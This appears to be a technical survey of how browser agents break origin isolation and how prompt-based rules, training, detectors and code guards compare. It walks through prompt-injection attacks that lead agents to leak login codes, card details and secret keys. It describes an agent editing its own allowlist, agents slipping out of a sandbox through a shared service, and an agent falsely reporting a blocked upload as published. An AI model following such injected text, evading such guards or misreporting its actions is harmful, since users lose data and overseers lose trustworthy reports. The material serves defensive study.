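# Enforcing origin isolation for browser agents: deterministic guards and prompt-based safeguards

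## Origins, browser agents and the kinds of safeguard

A web browser holds pages from many websites at once, and its same-origin policy stops scripts on one site from reading another site's data. Since 2025, companies such as Perplexity, OpenAI and Google have released browser agents, which are AI models that read web pages and click, type and navigate for a user. The same-origin policy does not stop an agent from reading a page on one site and typing what it found there into another. Developers can write a rule against this into the model's instructions, or they can put code outside the model that checks each action and blocks those that break the rule. The two approaches differ in how reliably they work, how much useful behaviour they prevent and how much they cost to run.

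### Origins and the same-origin policy

An origin is the combination of the scheme, host name and port of a web address. The scheme is http or its encrypted form, https. The host name identifies the server, and the port is a number that identifies a service on that server. If an address omits the port, the browser uses 80 for http and 443 for https. Two pages have the same origin only if all three parts are identical. The path, which identifies a particular page on the server, can differ.

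The table compares several addresses with a page at www.example.com that the browser loads over http on port 80. The examples follow those that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use to explain the rule in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*.

| Scheme | Host name | Port | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| http | www.example.com | 80 | Yes | Only the path can differ |
| https | www.example.com | 443 | No | Different scheme, hence a different default port |
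| http | www.example.com | 8080 | No | Different port |
| http | example.com | 80 | No | The "www" is missing, so the host name differs |

Each of these distinctions has a purpose. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the standard that defines the term, explains that someone who controls the network can alter a page sent over plain http. If the http and https versions of a site shared an origin, the altered page could attack the encrypted one. The full host name counts because a university may let students publish pages on its main address while it runs its grading system at a subdomain. The unit is still rough, since all the students' pages in that example share one origin.

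When a script requests data, the browser compares the origin of the script's page with the origin of the data and grants access only if they match. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the standard example of a user who has a bank's page open in one tab and an attacker's page in another. The attacker's scripts can neither read nor change the bank's page. The same holds if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame (an "iframe"), where the user sees both pages but neither page can read the other. Details vary between browser functions, and W3C's *Same Origin Policy* page opens with the remark that there is no single same-origin policy. The shared aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions elsewhere.

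According to Barth, the same-origin policy generally forbids reading from another origin but permits sending to it, because a browser that blocked all cross-origin requests could not even follow links. The policy therefore protects almost entirely by restricting reads, and this asymmetry matters a great deal for agents.

Browser code enforces the policy, and that code has bugs, so Chrome adds a second barrier called site isolation. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation* documentation, Chrome puts pages from different sites, including embedded frames, into separate operating-system processes and confines each process in a sandbox. It also keeps most sensitive data from other sites out of a page's process unless the server holding that data allows the transfer. An attacker who takes over one process, or reads its memory through a hardware flaw such as Spectre, therefore finds little data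 from other sites. The Chrome team counted 5 to 15 potentially exploitable bugs in the page-rendering components of each of five successive releases, so it assumes that some attackers will take over a process. A site is broader than an origin because it ignores subdomains and ports, so two origins from the same site can share a process. Isolating every site raised Chrome's memory use on desktop computers by about 10–13% with many tabs open.

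### How a browser agent works

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to the browser. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle of observing and then acting. The harness captures the current state of the page and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field, and the harness performs it in the browser. The cycle repeats with the changed page until the agent finishes the task, gets stuck or needs the user.

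Browser agents observe a page mainly through accessibility snapshots or screenshots. An accessibility snapshot is a text outline of the page, which software builds from the browser's internal tree of page elements (the Document Object Model, or DOM). Each element in the outline has a short reference, so if a "Submit" button is listed as e12, the model clicks it by naming e12. A screenshot is an image that the model interprets. Some agents combine the two; *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) gives the example of a DOM view paired with a synchronised screenshot. An agent that reads only the DOM may miss text that an attacker has put inside a picture. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that using both forms gives an attacker more opportunities.

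The model's context also includes a record of what it saw and did earlier, which Wang and colleagues call the interaction history. This history contains the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at each step. The agent needs it to compare prices from three shops, for example, but it also keeps anything the agent read on one page available after the agent moves to another.

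How much the agent can read depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. An agent that runs as a browser extension can access the tabs and logged-in sessions in the user's active browser. A second kind of agent launches a fresh browser on the user's computer with no saved logins, although the user may log in during a task. Remote agents run in a sandbox on someone else's machine and start with no access to the user's stored credentials, but some, such as OpenAI's Operator, can keep what the user enters between sessions.

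### Why the old rule does not bind the agent

The origin check runs when a script on one page tries to read data from another. An agent can carry data between pages without such a script. The browser shows the agent the first page as it would show it to the user, and the harness stores the text in the interaction history. Some steps later, the harness types text into the second page as a keyboard would. No script from the second origin tries to read data from the first, so the check never runs.

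Zverev and colleagues note that the same-origin policy does not govern flows that pass through the user, such as copying and pasting between sites. Browsers have always left this route open because people use it. A person who copies an address from one window to another does so deliberately. An agent uses the same route automatically, with the user's logins, and the user may not know what data the agent is moving.

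Site isolation fails for a similar reason. It keeps pages' memory in separate processes, but the harness gathers content from all the pages into one history. Writing for Chrome's security team, Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a compromised agent with unrestricted access to sites effectively bypasses site isolation and exposes the sites the user is logged in to.

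Attackers usually compromise an agent through indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in web content that the model treats as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same input and cannot reliably tell which to obey. An attacker can put the text on their own website or in a comment, review or embedded advertisement on a legitimate site.

In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. A user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a Reddit post on which an attacker had left a comment containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant read the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, triggered a one-time login code, opened the user's Gmail to read the code, and posted both the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. The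 attacker could then take over the Perplexity account without any further action by the user. Chaikin and Sahib wrote that protections like the same-origin policy are "effectively useless" against such an attack.

### One leak, with and without an attacker

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a recent order on a shop's website. The order page shows the items, the delivery address and the payment card details, which all enter the agent's history. The user then opens a form on a different site and asks the agent to fill it in. The form's owner has placed instructions on the page to enter the card details, and the model treats them as part of its task. The agent types the card details into the form and submits it.

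Data has moved from a source, the shop, to a sink, the form, which has a different origin. Any such movement is a cross-origin flow. Wang and colleagues, who built the SOPBench tests around cases like this one, call the flow a proactive violation when an attacker's injected text causes it and the user did not authorise it. The attacker needs to control only the sink, either as its owner or as an ordinary user who can post there. In cross-site scripting, an older attack, the attacker had to get a malicious script into the shop's own pages, which a careful shop could prevent. Here the shop may have made no mistake, and its operator cannot fix the page that causes the leak.

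The same card details can leak with no attacker involved. Suppose the page with the form also displays the shop's order page in an embedded frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page in a text box. The agent summarises everything visible, including the frame, and writes the order details into a box that belongs to the form's origin. Wang and colleagues call this a passive violation, meaning that data left the shop without an attack and without the user asking for it.

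Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the embedded-frame case works only if the sensitive page allows other sites to frame it and its cookie settings let the user's login work inside the frame, and that such frames seldom hold secrets on today's web. The two researchers worry more about the reverse arrangement, in which a malicious advertisement is framed on a sensitive page and its text leads the agent to leak the surrounding content. This is another proactive violation, and blocking other sites from framing the sensitive page would not prevent it.

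Some cross-origin flows are authorised. A user may well want the agent to copy a delivery address from a shop into a message to a friend, or to collect laptop specifications from several retailers in a note-taking app. These tasks involve the same browser steps as the leak, a read on one origin followed by a write on another. A rule against every cross-origin flow would stop the theft of the card details, but it would also block much of what people want agents for. It would still miss some harm within a single origin. Zverev and colleagues observe that an agent that posts private account details in a public comment on the same site has crossed no origin boundary.

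### Four kinds of safeguard

The easiest safeguard to add is a prompt-based one, a security rule in the model's instructions. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, includes a warning about prompt injection in its model's instructions. Chrome uses a related technique called spotlighting, which directs the model to prefer the user's and the system's instructions to anything on the page. A developer can add or change such a rule in minutes and apply it to any model. In the example, the developer might instruct the agent never to enter payment details just because a page asks for them, but whether the agent complies depends on the model.

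Training builds the same preference into the model. Google trains its Gemini model on known attacks, and other developers fine-tune models to separate instructions from data. The training adds no step while the agent works. The protection differs between models, though, and a company that builds an agent on another developer's model has to accept the protection that developer provides.

Detectors check a page for injected text, usually with a separate model that classifies the page as safe or suspect. If the page looks suspect, the harness holds back the agent's actions. A detector can miss an attack or flag a harmless page. Wang and colleagues note that it also has nothing to detect in a passive violation, because the page contains no injected text.

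A deterministic guard is code outside the model that allows or blocks an action by a fixed rule. For the shop and the form, the guard would compare the origin of the card details with the origin of the form, find that they differ, and pause the agent until the user approves or refuses. Nothing written on the form can change the result. But the comparison only works if the text can be traced to the shop, and by then the agent may have reworded it or mixed it with text from elsewhere. Some designs use a model to trace the text, which brings back part of the uncertainty that the fixed rule was meant to remove. Barth recorded in 2011 that some browsers had tried tracking data as it moved through the browser, and that this had proved difficult to implement.

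Zverev and colleagues class training and filters as probabilistic defences. Prompt-based rules belong in the same class, because all three make a leak less likely without ruling it out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who audited seven browsers, distinguish an agent that will not do something from one that cannot. An outside tester often cannot tell which kind they are testing, because a refusal looks the same in both cases.

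Products combine these methods. Parker describes all four in Chrome: spotlighting, training on known attacks, a classifier that checks every page the agent sees, and limits on the origins the agent may use. The origin limits combine a fixed list, which Chrome checks before the agent may visit sensitive sites such as banks, with a separate model that classifies new origins as relevant or irrelevant to the user's task.

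### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches their goal. If researchers run the form attack 100 times and the card details end up in the form 12 times, the rate is 12%. The rate depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues count a run as a success only when the data written to the sink exactly matches what the attacker asked for, so an agent that gave away a card number with one wrong digit, or only half of the details, would count as having resisted. The rate depends just as much on the attacks used, so a low rate against clumsy attacks is weak evidence that an agent would resist skilled attackers.

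A guard that blocked every action would score a perfect 0%, so that figure means little without the task completion rate, the share of ordinary tasks the agent finishes correctly. Zverev and colleagues argue that a benchmark must include harmless tasks that need cross-origin flows, because otherwise a guard that forbids all such flows appears not to reduce task completion.

Overhead is the extra time or money that a safeguard adds. If a task takes 60 seconds without a guard and 63 with it, the time overhead is 5%. A safeguard that makes additional calls to a model also adds a monetary cost, since the operator pays for each call. Approvals are hard to measure in time or money because they use up the user's attention. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people overlooked warnings and grew careless when prompts came too often, so the number of approvals a guard requests affects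 its security as well as its convenience.

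## What each kind of safeguard can guarantee in principle

### Instructions and attacks arrive together

A prompt-based safeguard reaches the model as text, and so does everything on the pages the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and a badly written website runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the website's command separate from the visitor's input so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence, whether the earlier tokens came from the developer, the user or a stranger's comment. David C thinks developers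 may never eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

The no-execute bit is a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data so that it can never run as a program. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether anyone could build memory protection on such a bit if it worked only with some probability. Similarly, a monitor that refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time lets the other 1% through, which an attacker can exploit.

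Suppose an instruction fails on 1% of hostile pages, meaning that the model follows the attacker's text instead of the rule. If the failure rate is p and the agent reads n hostile pages, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance passes 50% at the 69th page and reaches about 95% after 300 pages. A tenfold improvement, to a failure rate of 0.1%, still leaves a 26% chance over 300 pages, and the developer would need a rate of about one page in 5,800 to bring it down to 5%. One user may never meet 300 hostile pages, but an attacker who posts text where 300 people's agents will read it has the same odds of at least one success. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), who founded a company that makes such an agent, considers even a 1% rate unacceptable when the agent can use someone's bank, email and work accounts.

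The calculation assumes that each page is an independent trial with the same failure rate. Real failures probably cluster, because text that causes a failure on one page is likely to cause one on another. In the extreme case, all 300 pages carry the same text and the model always responds to it the same way. The chance of any failure is then 1%, but if the agent fails at all, it fails on all 300 pages. The average number of failures is three in both cases.

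The 1% failure rate is an average over the texts the testers happened to use. An attacker can try many versions of a text on their own copy of the agent and publish only one that works, and the failure rate for that version may be far higher. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper from an overlapping group of researchers, cites studies in which attackers kept defeating model-level defences without much extra effort.

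### Code that checks every access

The case for enforcing security in code goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious and able to run any program. The report proposed a reference monitor, which compares each attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. Its decision does not depend on why a program made the attempt. In a browser agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program, and the harness is a natural place for the monitor because the agent's clicks and keystrokes pass through it.

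Anderson set three conditions for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, because any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works. A Honeywell system of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each program inside its own memory, but the check stopped whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor made the monitor too large to analyse and test completely, because the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into the system several times, so Anderson did not regard it as tamper-proof.

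A language model used as the monitor falls far short of the size condition because nobody can test its response to every possible page. Anderson also discussed "tiger teams", groups who tested systems by attacking them. If a team failed to break in, the system's security remained unknown. The security of an instruction that has survived a round of attacks is likewise unknown.

Code can also fail to meet the conditions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own configuration file. Injected text led Amp to add commands to the list it could run without approval, so its guard was not tamper-proof. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests with some safeguards turned off, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents' sandboxes blocked direct internet access,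 but a shared service for downloading software could make requests for them, and nothing stopped the unauthorised ones. The paper treats this as a faulty implementation rather than evidence that code cannot contain capable models. That seems right, but "always invoked" is hard to satisfy in a system built from large shared services, and more capable agents will find more of the gaps.

### Labels for derived data

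A reference monitor can decide whether an agent may open a shop's order page, but that decision does not control where the card details go afterwards. Information-flow control restricts where data can go by attaching a label to it and copying that label to anything a program derives from the data.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the method its mathematical form. Every item belongs to a security class. The flow relation A → B means that data in class A may move into class B. The combining operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from several items. A program may write a value computed from items of classes A and B to a place of class C only if A ⊕ B → C. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of these categories. Combining two classes means taking their union, so a report based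 on medical and financial records has the class {medical, financial} and may go only to a place whose class includes both.

Labels that list the origins of data combine by union. Labels that list permitted readers combine by intersection, because only someone entitled to see every input should see the result. In both cases the combined label is at least as restrictive as each original. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from destinations that lack authorisation, from integrity labels, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input. Derived data counts as trusted only if all its inputs are trusted.

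Suppose an agent reads a delivery date on a shop's website and a flight date on an airline's, then writes, "Your parcel arrives while you are in Lisbon." Later it reads a public forum.

| Data | Origins | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Shop | User, shop | Yes |
| Flight date | Airline | User, airline | Yes |
| Sentence about the parcel | Shop, airline | User | Yes |
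| Forum comment | Forum | Anyone | No |
| Text based on all of these | Shop, airline, forum | User | No |

The agent may show the sentence to the user. If it tries to type the sentence into the airline's website, the guard pauses for approval because the airline is not a permitted reader. The sentence contains neither date, so a search for copied text would miss the flow, but the label still records where the information came from.

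Data can also leak without being copied. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, its value afterwards reveals whether a was zero, even when the assignment never runs. An agent that ticks a box on the airline's form only if the parcel is late has likewise told the airline something about the parcel. A guard that labels only typed text would miss this leak.

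Once the labels exist, the rule that uses them can be short. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an outside company's document, then an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside. The guard blocks any external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, so it blocks this email but would allow one based only on a public document. The rule is aimed at attacks, and it would also allow a passive violation, in which the agent has read nothing untrusted and sends out the internal file by mistake.

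### Why cautious labels spread

In an ordinary program, a tool can often work out which inputs affected a result. A language model processes its whole context together, and Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the only option for now is to assume that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. In the example, once the agent has read all three sites, everything it writes gets the label in the table's last row, even a search for the weather in Lisbon that doesn't depend on the shop or the forum. *APPA* (2026) states formally that the label of an agent's run can only stay the same or become more restrictive as the run continues. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. Eventually every item carries every label, and the guard must either block nearly everything or ask about it.

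Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep among cooperating agents. Most of their experiments used 1,000 generated tasks, each with 20 tool calls (a model's requests to perform actions). They marked some calls as sensitive and measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. The label spread less when more of the agents could communicate directly, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between the density of links and that share. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than in an ideal layout. Using more agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No layout prevented the spread. The simulation included no language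 model and no way to remove a label, so it measures creep under strict rules, not how often tasks fail.

A browser agent with a single history cannot divide its data in this way. On the same assumptions, if one of its 20 calls is sensitive and falls at a random point, that call and all later ones carry the label, an average of 10.5 calls. With four sensitive calls, the average is 16.8.

The traditional remedies are declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement, which lets a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Someone has to authorise each exception, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes authorising exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge. Finer labels would reduce the need for exceptions. The paper suggests that a web agent could label each piece of text with its origin, but the need for exceptions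 returns once the model combines the pieces.

### What code leaves open

A deterministic guard enforces its policy even if that policy is wrong. A guard that compares origins will miss a leak within a single site, even if its code works correctly. The coding agent Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had exempted ping, a command for testing network connections. Christodorescu and colleagues report that injected text caused the agent to send out secret keys using ping.

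Policies are harder to write for agents because the right policy depends on the task. For the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", Christodorescu and colleagues would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but deny it access to everything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then, its history contains untrusted text that could influence any model choosing the new permissions.

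A guard is also limited to the information available where it runs. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this in November 2026 with a coding agent that ran on one open-weight model. The agent did small tasks in a code repository, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attacked runs, injected text tried to make it leak a planted secret or change a protected file. Singh and Srinivasa compared five arrangements:

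- no added safeguard;
- a guard that checked each action the model proposed;
- a sandbox that cut off the network and made protected files read-only;
- the guard and sandbox together, with a mediator outside the sandbox that sent the requests the guard had approved;
- the same combination, with a check that refused any message containing a complete line from a secret file.

Each task ran twice under each arrangement, for 110 runs in a pilot and 300 in a larger set. The researchers judged harm from the files and the messages that arrived, and ignored the guards' logs.

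| Arrangement | Harmful attacked runs, pilot | Ordinary runs completed, pilot | Harmful attacked runs, larger set | Ordinary runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
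| The same, with line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the harm but also blocked every ordinary task that needed the network. The mediator allowed uploads again, but it also let some leaks through because its rule checked only where a message was going, even though it had access to the contents. As Singh and Srinivasa write, "destination authorization is not payload authorization", and a browser guard that checks only which site the agent is writing to has the same gap. The line check missed two leaks, both on one task, in which the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. It also missed encoded secrets in a separate test.

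In another test, the guard missed a write that referred to a protected file by an alias, because it compared file names as the agent wrote them. The sandbox acted on the actual file and stopped the write, but it could check only a message's network destination.

The researchers then tried a strict rule: the mediator could send only the exact text of a public report. This stopped both leaks, but it also stopped both legitimate uploads because the agent had written the line break as a backslash and an "n". After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the file, so a user could not rely on it to report what the guard had blocked. A version that accepted several forms of line break allowed both legitimate uploads and still stopped the leaks. But it allowed only one fixed message, and few web tasks are that predictable.

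These are small experiments with hand-written attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that zero harmful runs out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% on the same tasks. The results show that the gaps exist but give little idea of how often real agents would run into them.

### Where instructions do better

An instruction such as "share personal details only where the user would expect it" covers a pharmacy, an employer and a newly opened shop without anyone having to list the sites or decide in advance which fields matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for enforcement in code, accepts that the meaning of words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context and that formal policy languages cannot express it. It also accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls in code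 take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful.

Whether an agent should follow instructions on a web page also depends on context. An agent summarising a GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on a second one and read that too. The user would probably approve, even though text on a page changed the agent's plan. A fixed rule against following such text would prevent useful work, and a rule that allowed it would need another way to exclude attacks. A model can judge whether the new step serves the user's request.

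Models can also recognise a leak by its meaning. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a language-model checker that compares an agent's proposed output with protected records. It can catch a paraphrase or an inference that a search for patterns such as card numbers would miss. The design pairs this checker with a layer of ordinary code that the agent cannot influence, so the fixed rules still apply if someone deceives the model.

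A model used as a checker can fail in its own ways. Singh and Srinivasa tested a commercial-style combination of a scanner and a model judge. Eighteen actions reached the judge, which returned a usable verdict on six. On the other 12, it appears to have reached its 256-token limit before finishing an answer, and the system blocked those actions by default. When the researchers replayed all 18 with a higher limit, the judge returned a verdict to block every one. The encoded leaks in the same experiment never reached the judge.

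### Three questions about any guard

Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a policy that matches the user's intentions, accurate facts about what each action depends on, and interception of every action before it takes effect. Guarantees from other guards require the same three things.

The policy may come from a developer, the user, a website's operator or a model that interprets the user's request. Palumbo and colleagues' system can enforce handwritten rules and can also translate rules from ordinary language. If a model chooses the policy after reading untrusted pages, an attacker may be able to get permission for an action that the code will then correctly allow.

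A browser can record a page's origin without a model's help, but deciding whether a paragraph is private or which page a sentence came from may require a model's judgement. If the model assigns the wrong label, data can leak even when the check that uses the label works correctly.

What a safeguard can guarantee depends partly on whether code, a model or the user makes the final check. If code compares the label with the policy, the same inputs always give the same answer, and people can inspect the rule. If a model makes the decision, it has a failure rate, and the repeated-exposure calculation applies to that rate. If the guard asks the user for approval, the result depends on whether the user understands the request and is still paying attention.

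## What audits of browsers on the market have found

Vendors publish little about how their browser agents treat data from different origins, so outsiders have had to test the agents to find out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, carried out what they believe was the first systematic audit. In late January and early February 2026, they tested seven products by hand: Brave's Leo, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting in which it acts on pages, for a total of eight configurations. The browser vendors built all of these agents into their own products except Claude for Chrome, which is a browser extension.

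### How the tests worked

The researchers set up pages on two domains, each with a different sentence about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. One page mentioned cats and embedded a frame that mentioned horses. If an agent viewing the outer page answered that Alice likes horses, it had read the frame. Koalas appeared only in a second tab and donkeys only in a hidden page element. To test whether the agent saw the user's personalised version of the page, the word "pigs" appeared only for browsers with a certain cookie.

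To test actions, the researchers first asked each agent to type one word into a text field and another into a password field. They then opened a page containing the same instructions and told the agent to follow them. This is much easier than a real attack, because the user has invited the agent to follow the page's instructions. The researchers wanted to see whether the agent would respond to such instructions at all, and they did not try to develop sophisticated injections.

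The researchers recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once. If an agent failed or refused, they repeated the request at least three times in new chats. They also chose permissive settings for two products. Atlas in Agent Mode could use the researcher's logins, and Claude for Chrome could carry out its plans without asking for confirmation.

### Which boundaries the agents crossed

| Agent | Reads cross-origin frames | Reads cross-origin tabs | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Carries the current chat between tabs | Recalls past chats in other tabs |
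|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission | No | Yes |
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
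| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | No | Yes |

Four products gave the agent the contents of both same-origin and cross-origin frames. The configurations that withheld cross-origin frames also withheld same-origin ones, leaving the agent only the outer page. So none of the eight applied the same-origin policy to frames. Comet was the only agent whose access to other tabs depended on their origin. It read a second tab from the same origin but not one from a different origin. Copilot read any open tab without asking.

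Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome missed text outside the visible part of a cross-origin frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner infer that both agents received such frames only as images, probably in screenshots. A guard that filtered the page's DOM but not the screenshots would therefore not have hidden the frame's visible content from either agent.

All eight configurations saw pages as the logged-in user sees them. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside a cross-origin frame, because the extension had permission to access content on every domain. The researchers consider this the most dangerous capability an agent could have.

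### From access to attack

To steal data across origins, an attacker needs an agent that can both read the data and write it somewhere the attacker will see. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could do both. Copilot could read across tabs but could not type into a page, so it had no direct way to send the attacker what it had read.

The researchers completed the theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asked for a summary, the attacker's page got the agent to include the contents of a cross-origin frame and enter the summary in a form, which submitted itself to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded frame taking content from the page around it. On the other three products, simple injected instructions failed. One agent replied, "I cannot follow instructions that are embedded in web content". These products therefore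 depended on the model's resistance to injection for the protection that the same-origin policy used to give.

An attacker may also want the agent to act on another site, which the researchers call cross-origin action forgery. For example, a hostile page could have the agent fill in and submit a form on a site where the user is logged in. The same four products met the conditions for this attack. On Claude for Chrome, the researchers showed that instructions in an embedded frame could lead the agent to change the text of the surrounding page, which had a different origin. The agent first asked for confirmation and the researcher gave it, so the demonstration shows that the agent could make the change, but not that an attacker could cause it without that confirmation.

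Memory poisoning can work without an injected instruction. Several agents store what they read and draw on it later, so a false statement from one site can turn up in an answer about another. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals that Alice liked, drawn from many of the earlier pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and displays a false phone number. The agent may identify the site as fraudulent at the time but have no record of which page the number came from when the user later asks for it. They saw a mild form of this confusion in Atlas, which mixed up the contents of tabs they had specified. In a University of Washington news article, Roesner suggests that agents mix information from different origins because they revise and compress their memories. A guard that relies on where a fact came from would have to preserve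 that record through the compression.

### What a refusal tells a tester

Firefox AI Mode is the clearest case of an agent that could not cross the origin boundary. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, Firefox sends the chatbot a request containing the outer page's title and text. The request appears in the chat window, so the researchers could see that it contained nothing from the embedded frame and no sign that a frame existed. The model never receives the frame's text, so that text cannot influence it, however persuasive. The trade-off is that the agent can do very little.

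Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini, by contrast, typed into a page when the user asked but declined when the instruction came from the page. Since they were able to type, the refusal came from the model.

Most of the other results are harder to interpret, because the tester sees only the agent's answers. When asked about frames, Copilot repeatedly answered that nothing in the page content it had retrieved suggested there were any. This consistency suggests that Edge withheld the frames from the model, but a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials and never did in the final ones. The researchers infer from this inconsistency that the model was withholding the text, but a change to the product between the trials could have produced the same results.

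Repeating the test does not settle the matter either. Suppose an agent crosses the boundary in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent. It will still fail to cross in all four attempts, the first and three repeats, about 66% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, four failures are compatible with a true crossing rate as high as 53%. Inspecting even once the request that Firefox sends gives better evidence than any number of refusals.

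A "yes" in the table is much stronger evidence than a "no", because one success proves that a path exists. But it doesn't show how often the path works on ordinary websites or when a skilled attacker uses it. Estimating that takes many automated runs, which other researchers have done for Comet and Atlas.

### How the vendors replied

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers describe as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the university's article, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

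The theft on Atlas did move data from one origin to another, but the researchers used a simplified injection, and OpenAI sees nothing to fix until someone shows an attack that gets past the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner assume that an attack eventually will, and ask what the browser would then prevent. Chrome's developers designed site isolation on a similar assumption, that attackers will eventually take over a page's process. The researchers' approach seems sounder for software that holds people's bank and email logins.

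The researchers advise users to avoid these products for now. Their April 2026 FAQ warns most strongly against Claude for Chrome, because it can run scripts, and rates Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work. The researchers have published their test pages and prompts so others can repeat the tests.

### Working attacks on unnamed browsers

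The audit did not determine whether better injections would succeed. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2026, answers that question for several products. It does not name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers cannot match its results to the rows of the table above or reproduce them.

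Trail of Bits divides the system into four trust zones: the chat, including the agent's history; the servers of outside companies, chiefly the one that runs the model; the websites the user visits, each origin being a zone of its own; and the wider internet, where attackers are. It then names four kinds of unsafe movement between them:

- untrusted content enters the chat (injection);
- private data from a website enters the chat;
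- data from the chat changes the user's state on a website, for example by logging them in;
- data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside.

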